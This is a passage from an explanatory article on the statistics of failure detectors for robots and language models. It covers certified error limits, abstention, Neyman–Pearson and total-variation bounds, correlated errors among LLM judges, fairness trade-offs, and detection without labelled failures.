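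| False-alarm limit | Minimum early detection | Certified runs | False-alarm limit held, unseen tasks | Detection minimum held, unseen tasks | Max-conformal: limit held | Functional conformal: limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | 57% / 50% | 71% / 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 57% / 14% | 64% / 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 57% / 21% | 79% / 21% |
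| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 57% / 7% | 79% / 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 57% / 0% | 71% / 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 64% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 71% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

On familiar tasks, both limits held in every certified run. For false-alarm limits of 15% and above, four to seven of the 14 runs got no certificate. This is partly because, for each false-alarm limit, Podolinsky and colleagues searched for the highest minimum detection rate that at least half of the runs could certify. The guarantee covers only limits fixed beforehand, and Rava and Gang note the same restriction for their method.

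Some of the certificates guarantee very little. A detector that raised alarms at random on 15% of episodes would meet the limits in the second row, provided the alarms came early enough. Podolinsky and colleagues also use the two limits to calculate a minimum alarm precision. In that row it is 58%, which is just the share of calibration episodes that failed.

On familiar tasks, the certified runs averaged 10.4% false alarms and 58.1% early detection, much better than the certified 20% maximum and 35% minimum. More calibration data would allow certified limits closer to these averages.

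On familiar tasks, max-conformal calibration had a mean false-alarm rate of 9.3% for a 10% limit and 19.2% for a 20% limit, so its average guarantee held. It met the limit in only 57% to 71% of runs, which is roughly what one should expect from a guarantee that holds on average. Podolinsky and colleagues cite this per-run result when they write that existing methods can give a false sense of safety. The danger is that an operator might mistake the average guarantee for a guarantee about one particular detector.

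None of the methods has a guarantee on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test did better largely because its strict test leaves a wide safety margin. With a 20% limit on false alarms, its certified runs averaged 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% early detection. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% limit averaged almost the same over all 14 runs, 15.6% and 35.3%. An operator could therefore get a similar margin by aiming for half the acceptable false-alarm rate, but wouldn't be warned if the detector was too weak to meet both limits.

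The percentages for unseen tasks are also rough, since they cover seven to ten runs, some of which share unseen tasks. The real robot arm has no certificates because each of its calibration sets had only 12 to 14 successes. By our calculation, even a detector with no false alarms on 14 successes couldn't have passed the test for a limit below 35%.

### Leaving cases undecided

A third output can make both limits attainable when no single threshold meets them. Rava and Gang use two thresholds. In terms of failure detection, the detector raises an alarm above the upper one, clears the case below the lower one, and returns "undecided" in between. The limits then apply only to cases with a decision. For misses, the limited rate is

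failures cleared / (failures cleared + failures with an alarm).

The two normal curves in their simulation are two standard deviations apart, so no single threshold brings both error rates below 15.9%. If the detector instead leaves a case undecided when its score is within 0.4 standard deviations of the midpoint between the curves, it raises an alarm on 72.5% of failures, clears 8.1% and leaves 19.4% undecided. The miss rate among decided failures is then 8.1/80.6, or 10%, and by symmetry the false-alarm rate among decided non-failures is also 10%.

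This example assumes that the developer knows both curves. With real data, Rava and Gang test every pair of thresholds on held-out cases and keep the pairs with strong evidence that both error rates are within their limits. They then combine the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold from these pairs. The combined pair also passes the test. It clears the same failures as the pair that supplied the lower threshold and raises alarms on at least as many other failures, so the evidence that the miss rate is within its limit is at least as strong. The same reasoning applies to false alarms and the pair that supplied the upper threshold.

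Testing so many pairs would normally require a stricter standard for each. Rava and Gang avoid this by proving that, within each class, the evidence for every pair that breaks the limit stays below a single random process. They calculate the exact probability that this process crosses the passing mark, so one calculation covers all the pairs. Both limits then hold with 95% confidence.

The guarantee increases the number of undecided cases. With 500 calibration cases from each class, Rava and Gang's method left 42.2% of cases undecided in the example above, compared with 19.4% for someone who knows the curves. When the curves were three standard deviations apart, it left 1.7% undecided. An earlier method, which requires only that the observed error rates are within the limits, left fewer cases undecided but broke at least one true limit in 50% to 77% of repetitions. Rava and Gang's method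 did so in at most 0.54%, far below the 5% they allow, so it may be more cautious than necessary.

The share of cases left undecided can be much higher on real data. Rava and Gang also predicted whether 6,172 people in Florida would reoffend within two years, using their age, number of earlier offences and a commercial risk score. The method left 35.5% of people undecided with a 30% limit on both errors, 64.0% with a 25% limit and 95.8% with a 20% limit. With the 25% limit, two versions of Learn-then-Test left 74.2% and 79.0% undecided.

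A person or another system still has to deal with the undecided cases. In the example with normal curves, clearing them all would raise the miss rate to 27.5%, and raising an alarm on them all would raise the false-alarm rate to the same level. A drone about to hit an obstacle can't wait for a reviewer, so it would have to treat "undecided" as an alarm. If a filter left 19.4% of a million cases undecided, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 1,600 hours.

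### Limiting failures among cleared cases

FactTest, a 2024 method, applies the Neyman–Pearson approach to language models by capping the share of wrong answers that it accepts as correct. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, limit a different rate, the share of cleared cases that are failures. They study models that give a score between 0 and 1 to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a document is relevant. If no threshold passes the test for this limit, the system takes the cautious action in every case, such as blocking every prompt.

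They compared three ways to choose the threshold on 47 combinations of a model and a data set, with six limits from 5% to 50%:

- Setting the threshold equal to the limit would be safe if the scores were calibrated probabilities. On test data, the share of failures among cleared cases was above the limit in 42.0% of the settings where they could measure it.
- Choosing the most useful threshold that met the limit on calibration data led to a rate above the limit in 51.7% of settings.
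- Learn-then-Test, with 90% confidence, led to a rate above the limit in 7.8% of settings.

Learn-then-Test found a threshold in only 153 of the 282 settings, including just 10 of the 47 with the 5% limit. A setting where it finds no threshold counts as a success under its guarantee, so its failure rate is 12 out of 282, or 4.3%, compared with the allowed 10%. Some of those 12 failures may be due to chance in the test data.

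Certification can make a filter less strict. On one set of prompts, at most 15% of the cleared prompts were allowed to be harmful. A model called Jev cleared 68.7% of harmless prompts when its threshold was set equal to that limit. Choosing the threshold with Learn-then-Test raised this to 96.8%, and 12.8% of the cleared prompts were harmful. A better detector also makes certificates easier to get. Fine-tuning one small model raised its number of certified settings from 13 to 31 out of 36.

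When failures are rare, a detector can meet a limit on the share of failures among cleared cases and still miss many failures. The detector in the first section misses 20% of failures, yet only 1.2% of the cases it clears are failures. Even a detector that never raises an alarm can meet this limit, just as it can meet a limit on misses as a share of all cases. This problem doesn't arise in the data sets of Messoudi and Mansar, where 44% to 67% of test cases belong to the class that the detector must not miss.

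The two kinds of limit also need different data. By Messoudi and Mansar's formula, a 5% limit with 95% confidence again needs at least 59 cases, but these are cleared cases instead of failures. Cleared cases are easy to collect, but a useful limit has to be well below the prevalence of failures. If one case in 10,000 is a failure, a limit of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cleared cases with no failures among them.

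### When conditions change

A certificate for the miss rate or the false-alarm rate remains valid if only the prevalence of failures changes, because neither rate depends on prevalence. Rava and Gang prove the same for their method, which can leave cases undecided. A limit on the share of failures among cleared cases may no longer hold after such a change. If failures made up half of all cases, the detector in the first section would have the same miss rate, but 18% of the cases it cleared would be failures.

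Even a certified miss rate can be wrong if failures start to look different from those in the calibration data. Suppose failure scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives a miss rate of exactly 5%. If all failures then scored half a standard deviation lower, the detector would miss 12.6% of them, and no one could detect the increase from the original calibration data.

In *Neyman-Pearson Classification Under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) study what a developer can do with many labelled cases from the old conditions but few from the new ones. A detector that stays within the cap in the old conditions may exceed it in the new ones. A stricter cap on the old data could prevent this, but the developer doesn't know how strict it should be, and an overly strict cap makes the other error much more common.

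Their procedure first uses the few new cases to find detectors that approximately meet the cap and do nearly as well as possible on the other error. It then finds the lowest cap, at or above the original, that at least one of these detectors can meet on the old data, and drops the detectors that can't meet it. Finally, it chooses among the remaining detectors using old and new cases of the other class. Kalan and colleagues prove that the resulting detector is about as good as one chosen using only the new cases if the old cases are uninformative, and better if they are informative.

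The true error can exceed the cap by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new cases from the capped class, so this isn't a certificate in the sense used above. With 100 such cases, the amount is 10 percentage points times a constant. A developer who needs a firm 5% cap on misses and has 59 failures from the new conditions can use those failures to set a new threshold with the rule of Tong, Feng and Li.

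### Why a certificate can't cover each individual case

All these guarantees concern an average rate over many cases, and error rates can differ greatly between kinds of case. Suppose 90% of failures are easy to detect and the detector catches all of them, and it misses half of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but when a robot has one of the harder failures, there is a 50% chance that the detector raises no alarm.

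A developer can certify the miss rate for particular groups, such as flights at night, if the groups are fixed beforehand and each contains enough failures. For example, a developer might want 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% in all ten of its groups. If the allowed 5% chance of error is divided equally among the groups, each needs at least 104 failures, for a total of at least 1,040.

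No method can guarantee the rate for every possible observation without further assumptions. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number. With continuous inputs and finite data, a method that guaranteed the right coverage for every input would have to give intervals of infinite average length. Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) start from this result and study weaker forms of the guarantee.

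Failure detectors face a similar limit. Suppose a method guaranteed that, for every possible camera image, the detector would miss at most 5% of the failures that follow that image, whatever the distribution of images and failures. Even if an image looks harmless, images almost identical to it might always come before a crash but be so rare that the calibration data almost certainly contain none of them. The data would then look the same as if those images were harmless, so to meet the guarantee, the detector would have to raise an alarm on them about 95% of the time in either case. This is true of every image, so the detector would raise alarms almost constantly. A developer can avoid this by assuming that similar images carry similar risks, but no finite data set can confirm that assumption for every image.

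## How low can both error rates go for any detector?

The lowest error rates a detector can reach depend on how much failures and non-failures overlap in what it observes. Both rates can be zero if the two never look alike. If they are always indistinguishable, a detector that catches 90% of failures must also raise alarms on 90% of non-failures. Better training or a better threshold can bring a detector closer to the limit set by this overlap, but changing the limit requires giving the detector different observations.

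### The best possible curve

An observation's likelihood ratio is how many times as common it is among failures as among non-failures. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, a detector catches the most failures under any cap on the false-alarm rate by raising an alarm whenever this ratio is above some threshold η. Varying η traces the best trade-off curve that any detector using the same observations can achieve.

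The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a short proof, which builds on the rule for the lowest expected cost. That rule puts the threshold on the likelihood ratio at (1 − π)/(πr). For any η, one can choose a cost ratio r that makes this expression equal to η, so the rule with threshold η has the lowest possible value of

πr × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR.

If another rule raised no more false alarms and missed fewer failures, its value would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The cost ratio is only a device in this proof, so the result holds whatever the real costs are. Changing the real costs moves the best operating point along the curve but does not change the curve.

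*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) proves the lemma by comparing the observations on which two rules disagree. In the toy problem, the detector receives o, and a failure occurs when o plus some unseen noise reaches 1. The rule "alarm if o ≥ 0.25" has a false-alarm rate of 29.5%. A rival rule could ignore values of o from 0.25 to 0.5 and instead raise alarms on values from about 0.03 to 0.25. Its false-alarm rate would be the same, but it would miss the 19% of all failures that fall in the first range and catch only the 6% that fall in the second. The likelihood ratio is above 1 in the first range and below 1 in the second, so the rival rule must catch fewer failures.

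The best ROC curve is also concave, meaning it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This is because choosing at random between the rules at the two ends of the line can reach any point on it, and the best curve can't be worse than that. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) points out that other detectors' curves need not be concave. If a measured curve has a dent too large to be chance, the score ranks some cases in the wrong order, and a better detector exists.

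### The lowest possible sum of the two rates

Total variation distance (TV) measures the overlap between failures and non-failures. For any set of possible observations, a failure has some probability of falling in the set, and so does a non-failure. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets.

The observations that trigger an alarm are one such set. A failure falls in it with probability 1 − FNR, and a non-failure with probability FPR. The difference can't exceed TV, so

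FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − TV.

The likelihood-ratio rule with η = 1 reaches this limit because it raises alarms on exactly the observations that are at least as common among failures as among non-failures.

An operator who wants both rates to be at most 5% therefore needs a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.9. If the observations follow two normal curves with equal spread, their means must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

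In the toy problem, the likelihood ratio 7o/(2 − o) reaches 1 at o = 1/4, which is the best threshold for r = 7. The miss rate there is 1/16 and the false-alarm rate is 33/112. They add up to 5/14, or 35.7%, so TV is 9/14. No detector that receives only o can have a lower total, even if its developer has unlimited data.

Most operating points don't reach this limit. The toy detector's two error rates are equal at a threshold of about 0.45, where both are 20.1%, for a sum of 40.2%. Targets for the two rates can therefore add up to more than 1 − TV and still be impossible to meet together. For example, a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10% add up to 40%, but with 30% misses, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 15.8%.

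The limit applies only to detectors that leave no case undecided.

### A ceiling on the area under the curve

TV also limits AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random non-failure. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived the limit for detectors of AI-written text, but it holds for any two distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

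This formula follows from the previous limit. At any false-alarm rate, the detection rate can be at most FPR + TV, and never more than 1. On the ROC graph, these two limits cut off a triangle in the top-left corner whose two shorter sides both have length 1 − TV. The area under the curve can therefore be at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula written differently.

For the toy problem, the ceiling is 0.936. To find the best AUROC that a detector can actually reach, note that o has density 2o among failures, and that a share (4 + 4o − o²)/7 of non-failures have a lower value than a given o between 0 and 1. The AUROC is then

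∫ 2o(4 + 4o − o²)/7 do, from o = 0 to o = 1,

which is 37/42, or 0.881.

The best detector falls short of the ceiling because reaching it requires an unusual mix of cases, in which a fraction TV of failures and the same fraction of non-failures are unmistakable and all other cases look identical. In the toy problem, 57% of non-failures are unmistakable because o is negative, but no value of o proves that a failure is coming. By our calculation, the best AUROC is also never below (1 + TV)/2, which is 0.821 here.

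The same reasoning can be used to quickly check published figures. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 must have some threshold at which its two error rates add up to at most √(2 × 0.05), or 31.6%.

### Richer observations and further processing

Giving a detector an additional observation can raise TV but never lower it, because the detector can always ignore the observation. If the toy detector also received the noise ε, it would know exactly which cases fail, and TV would be 1. If it learned only whether ε is positive, it could raise an alarm when ε is positive and o is at least 1/8. We calculate that this rule would miss 1.6% of failures and have a false-alarm rate of 10.9%. The lowest possible sum of the two rates would fall from 35.7% to 12.5%.

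Processing an observation never raises TV, as Michel and Näf (2020) note in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*. Any set of processed values corresponds to a set of original observations, so processing can't improve the separation between failures and non-failures, and it can easily worsen it. If the toy detector receives only the answer to "is o at least 0.5?", TV drops from 9/14 to 8/14. If the question is "is o at least 0.25?", TV stays at 9/14, but the operator loses nearly all choice of threshold. A processed observation that is good enough for one cost ratio can therefore be poor for another.

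A larger neural network trained on more examples may be a much better detector, because its score can come closer to the true likelihood ratio, but it can't extract more information from a camera image than the image contains. Once a detector is near that limit, lowering both error rates further requires another sensor, a better viewpoint or more time. When Farid and colleagues hid some obstacles behind others, the drone's first image couldn't show the hidden ones directly. Later images could, but by then the drone had less time to stop.

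### Gains from repeated observations

Several observations of the same case can reveal a failure that one observation can't. Suppose that, among failures and among non-failures alike, the observations are independent of one another. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that TV then approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of observations grows, provided that a single observation carries any information at all. If TV is the distance for one observation, standard inequalities give limits for n of them:

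(1 − TV)ⁿ ≤ lowest possible FPR + FNR ≤ (1 − TV²)^(n/2).

With a TV of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90% after a single observation. Bringing the sum below 10% takes at least 22 observations and at most 459, depending on the kind of evidence. If each observation of a failure has a 10% chance of showing an unmistakable sign, 22 are enough. If each observation is like a flip of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time for failures and 45% of the time for non-failures, we calculate that it takes about 270.

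A detector gains less from correlated readings because they share some of the same noise. Suppose readings are normally distributed, with the means for failures and non-failures one standard deviation apart. The table shows the lowest error rate that a detector can achieve for both errors at once, first with independent readings and then with a correlation of 0.2 between any two readings of the same case.

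| Readings | Both error rates, independent | Both error rates, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 21.5% |
| 9 | 6.7% | 17.6% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 13.6% |

With correlation ρ, n readings are worth as much as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, even unlimited readings are worth only five independent ones, and the error rates never fall below 13.2%.

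Asking a language model the same question repeatedly has this problem, because it often repeats its wrong answers. Errors are also correlated across different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

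Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible interpretations, and the panel might do better on clearer questions.

Accurate models can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. Ten judgements from five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5 independent votes.

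Kohli writes that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes, but this assumes that any added judges are as correlated as the original nine. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the most capable models correlated at only 0.07 with those of smaller ones. Adding five small models to six capable ones raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent votes don't guarantee a better decision, however. This mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models named above reached 93.3% on their own. On another of Kohli's data sets, the panel was right on 77.7% of items and the best single judge on 84.2%. The extra votes can't have reduced the available information, and the best rule for combining nine votes can't do worse than copying one of them, so the losses must come from combining the votes by majority.

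Kohli concludes that the panel is limited by correlation between judges, not by the method of combining their votes, because established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. But on the same data set, copying the best judge would close nearly half of the gap. The methods Kohli tested weight judges by accuracy but don't model which judges err together, so they aren't the likelihood-ratio rule for correlated votes.

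### What a test can show about the limit

Nobody knows the true distributions of failures and non-failures, so developers have to learn about TV from tests. Any detector's true error rates give a lower limit on TV, because TV is at least 1 − FPR − FNR. The detector in the first section misses 20% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so if these are its true rates, TV is at least 0.7.

To allow for limited data, Michel and Näf subtract a margin of 1.645 standard errors for 95% confidence. With 50 failures and 950 non-failures, the margin is 0.094, so TV is at least 0.61 and the best possible detector's error rates add up to at most 39%. The confidence level is approximate for small samples, and the exact binomial intervals from the section on trade-off curves give a more cautious lower limit of 0.54 for TV.

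Failures can be detectable even when a particular detector performs poorly. Michel and Näf give an example with two groups of data points in which only 1% of the second group differs noticeably from the first, which we calculate gives a true TV of about 0.0097. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on 10,000 points from each group. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it assigned 48.8% of the first group and 48.5% of the second to the second group, so it seemed to have learned nothing. With a threshold of 0.7, it flagged 13 points from the first group and 75 from the second, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If the second group were failures, a developer who tried only the usual threshold might have concluded that they were undetectable.

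Without further assumptions, no amount of ordinary test data can prove that TV is low. When every observation is different, as with camera images, some pattern no one has looked for might perfectly separate failures from non-failures.

A simulator can provide better evidence, because a developer can hold the observation fixed and rerun the rest of the episode with different hidden conditions. If p is the share of reruns that fail, the lowest possible sum of the error rates is the average, over all cases, of the smaller of

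p/π and (1 − p)/(1 − π).

In the toy problem, this average is 5/14, as it should be. Each observation needs many reruns because random errors in p make the average too low, which makes the limit look better than it is.

### Noise and repairable faults

A developer whose detector performs poorly needs to know how much of the problem can be fixed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies this for classifiers that, like Chow's reading machine, reject the cases they are least confident about.

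They compare each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If the accuracy is 80%, the ideal classifier makes no errors until it answers more than 80% of cases. If it answers 90%, it is right on 80/90, or 89%, of them. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between a real classifier and this ideal to five sources:

- noise, meaning that the observation doesn't determine the right answer
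- a model too limited to learn the best rule
- confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order
- too little data
- incomplete training, or conditions that have changed since training.

Noise is the only irreducible part of the error, and it is irreducible only for the given observations. In the toy problem, suppose the detector clears the 87.5% of cases with the lowest values of o, which is also the share of cases that don't fail. The ideal detector would clear none of the failures, but the best real one clears 56% of them, so only 92.0% of the cases it clears are safe. The eight-point shortfall from 100% is entirely due to noise, so no training method could close it.

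Ranking faults can be repaired, but not by recalibrating the scores with a rising curve, as Platt scaling does. This makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order, so the trade-off curve doesn't change. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, can reorder cases slightly when there are several classes. Rabanser and Papernot found that it left the gap largely unchanged, and that averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. They also suggest training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking has a repairable fault.

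The analysis was tried on Gemma 3, a language model from Google, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average gap, taken over all shares of questions answered, is 0 for a perfect ranking. It was 0.107 for a version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for one with 12 billion. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

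Rabanser and Papernot attribute the difference between the quarters to irreducible noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably includes questions that have clear answers but are hard for models. A better model could reduce the part of the gap that comes from those questions. Having several experts answer each question independently would better distinguish irreducible noise from difficulty for models.

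Their formula caps the gap at the sum of the five terms, but the gap can exceed the sum as printed. Suppose a classifier always answers "yes", and "yes" is right for a random 10% of questions. If it answers only a few questions, the gap is 90 points, but the printed terms add up to 10 with unlimited data and no training faults. The limit holds if the second term instead measures how much more often the classifier errs than the best possible one. Even then, the sum is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show exactly how much each source contributes. Rabanser and Papernot also count all errors equally and leave unequal costs to future work.

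### Groups with different failure rates

An operator who runs one detector on several kinds of task might want it to perform equally well on all of them. If the tasks have different failure rates, some measure of performance nearly always has to differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the formula for alarm precision (PPV) to show why:

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

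If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but a different prevalence of failures, their false-alarm rates must differ.

Suppose a coding agent fails at 20% of its tasks of one type and 5% of another, and the operator wants a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 10% for both. Among 1,000 tasks of the first type, the detector must catch 180 of the 200 failures and can raise at most 45 false alarms, which is 5.6% of the 800 successes. Among 1,000 tasks of the second type, it must catch 45 of the 50 failures and can raise only about 11 false alarms, or 1.2% of the 950 successes.

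*Fairness Metrics* (2020) treats perfect prediction as the only exception, but the equation also allows a detector that never raises a false alarm. Such a detector has 100% precision and a false-alarm rate of zero in every group, even if it misses half of the failures in each.

Chouldechova developed the argument in an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company that sells COMPAS replied that its precision was the same for both groups. Both claims can be true, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white ones did. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high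 for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They consider a score that is a calibrated probability in both groups. They also require that failures have the same average score x in both groups, and that non-failures have the same average score y. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its prevalence:

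πx + (1 − π)y = π, so (1 − π)y = π(1 − x).

If x is 0.6, for example, y must be 0.1 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.02 at 5%. The same x and y can fit two different prevalences only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the conditions hold approximately, either prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly the same prevalence.

The operator of the coding agent must therefore decide what to keep equal, and the table shows four choices. In each cell, the first figure is for the tasks that fail 20% of the time and the second is for those that fail 5% of the time. We assumed that scores follow normal curves with equal spread. In the last three rows, the curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart for both types of task.

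| Kept equal | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 10% / 10% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 80% / 80% |
| Both error rates | 10% / 10% | 5.6% / 5.6% | 80% / 46% |
| Precision only | 10% / 31% | 5.6% / 0.9% | 80% / 80% |
| Cost ratio (r = 2.6) | 10% / 23% | 5.6% / 1.7% | 80% / 71% |

The first choice is possible only if the detector works better on the tasks that rarely fail, with curves 3.5 standard deviations apart. If a miss is 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm for both types of task, the last row gives the least total harm. All three measures then differ between the types, even though the operator weighs misses and false alarms the same way for both.

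## Can failures be detected without labelled examples of failure?

A developer can train a detector on successful runs alone to flag runs that look unusual. Successful runs are also enough to set a conformal threshold that limits false alarms. But a developer can't use them to limit the miss rate, because they contain no information about what scores the detector will give failures.

Suppose the scores of successes follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If failures have the same spread and average 3, the detector misses 9% of them. If they average 1, it misses 74%, and if they score just like successes, it misses 95%. Successes look the same in all three cases, so analysing them cannot show which case applies. To limit misses, a developer needs either labelled failures or an assumption about how failures differ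 from successes.

### A robot detector trained only on successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe FAIL-Detect, a detector for robot arms that learn by imitating people. They avoid failure data because such robots fail in too many ways to list. When one robot had to put a square nut on a peg, it dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. The method has three steps:

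1. Train a score on successful demonstrations. The most consistent score comes from a network that learns to turn the robot's observations into random noise with a standard normal distribution. Unusual observations tend to produce noise values far from zero, and the score is the sum of their squares.
2. Run the robot, keep the successful runs, and use some of them to calculate the average score at each time step.
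3. Use the other successful runs to decide how far above this average the threshold should be, so that a new success stays below it throughout with a probability of at least 95%.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that raise no alarm. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate added up to about 48% in simulation and 52% on real robots. If the false-alarm rate in simulation averaged 5%, the miss rate was about 43%. Choosing the best score after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

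The limit on false alarms can fail when conditions change. In some real-robot tests, the towel started out crumpled or was a new colour. Some detectors that kept their thresholds from the original conditions then raised alarms on nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. They also tried recalibrating on successes from the new conditions, but step 3 used only 12 to 14 runs for some of their real-robot thresholds. With 14 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that conformal calibration can guarantee is 1/15, or 6.7%.

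Collecting successes usually produces failures too. In a simulated tool-hanging task, calibration used 747 successes from a robot that succeeded 77% of the time. We calculate that collecting them would also have produced about 220 failures, enough to certify a limit on the miss rate. A developer can therefore train a detector on successes alone and still use the failures to set its threshold. This is harder when failures are rare. One real robot folded a towel correctly in 48 of 50 runs, leaving only two failures.

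### The hallucination-detection game

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector that learns only from true statements can tell if a language model produces false ones (hallucinations). They study this as a mathematical game based on Gold's 1967 work on how a learner could identify a language from examples.

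In the game, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the truth, K, and also picks a set G of statements that the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

At each step, the adversary reveals one true statement. It can choose any order and repeat statements, but every true statement must eventually appear. The detector can check a finite number of times whether particular statements belong to G or to a candidate language. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates.

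The detector succeeds "in the limit" if every guess it makes after some finite number of steps is correct. This number can be arbitrarily large, and the detector need not indicate when it has reached it.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can always succeed if and only if a learner could identify K in the limit from the same examples. The "if" direction is simple, because once a learner has identified K, the detector can search through more and more statements for one that is in G but not in K.

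For the other direction, suppose a successful detector exists. A learner can run it on each candidate language as if that language were the model's output. The learner rejects a candidate that lacks some true statement when that statement appears. If a candidate contains all of K and more, the detector eventually reports a hallucination. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that passes both checks, and this guess eventually settles on K.

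Angluin showed in 1980 when such identification is possible. Each candidate language must contain a finite set of telltale statements, such that no smaller candidate inside that language contains them all. Many lists of languages don't meet this condition.

### Languages that correct examples cannot separate

Suppose each whole number stands for a statement, and the true statements are either the even numbers or all whole numbers. The model can produce any number, so it hallucinates only if the true statements are the even numbers. In that case, a detector that sees only true examples, such as 2, 4 and 6, can never be certain that the model hallucinates, however many it sees, because they would also be true if all whole numbers were. A single labelled error, "3 is false", would settle the question.

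The detector can still succeed in the limit, because it doesn't have to be certain. It guesses that only even numbers are true until it sees an odd one, then guesses that all numbers are true. If all numbers are true, an odd one eventually appears. Otherwise, the first guess was already right.

Detection becomes impossible with a longer list of candidates. Suppose the truth might be all whole numbers or, for any n, only the numbers from 1 to n. The model can again produce any number. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector reports that the model hallucinates. A successful detector must do so eventually, because 1 might be the only true statement. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector does so again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

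The paper's example is a different list, made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Karbasi and colleagues write that no detector exists for this list, but by Angluin's condition one does, since the smallest number shown so far eventually identifies the language. This mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

### What labelled errors add

If the adversary must instead list every statement with a label, true or false, detection in the limit is always possible. The detector reports a hallucination once it reaches a statement labelled false that the model can produce. Any false statement the model can produce eventually appears in the list with its label.

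This detector waits until someone labels a false statement that the model can produce, so it doesn't learn to recognise new errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a modest number of labelled errors is enough, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many are needed. They do cite experiments in which labels helped. In one, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on a model's internal activations, using sentences labelled true or false, and it did much better than methods based on the model's probabilities.

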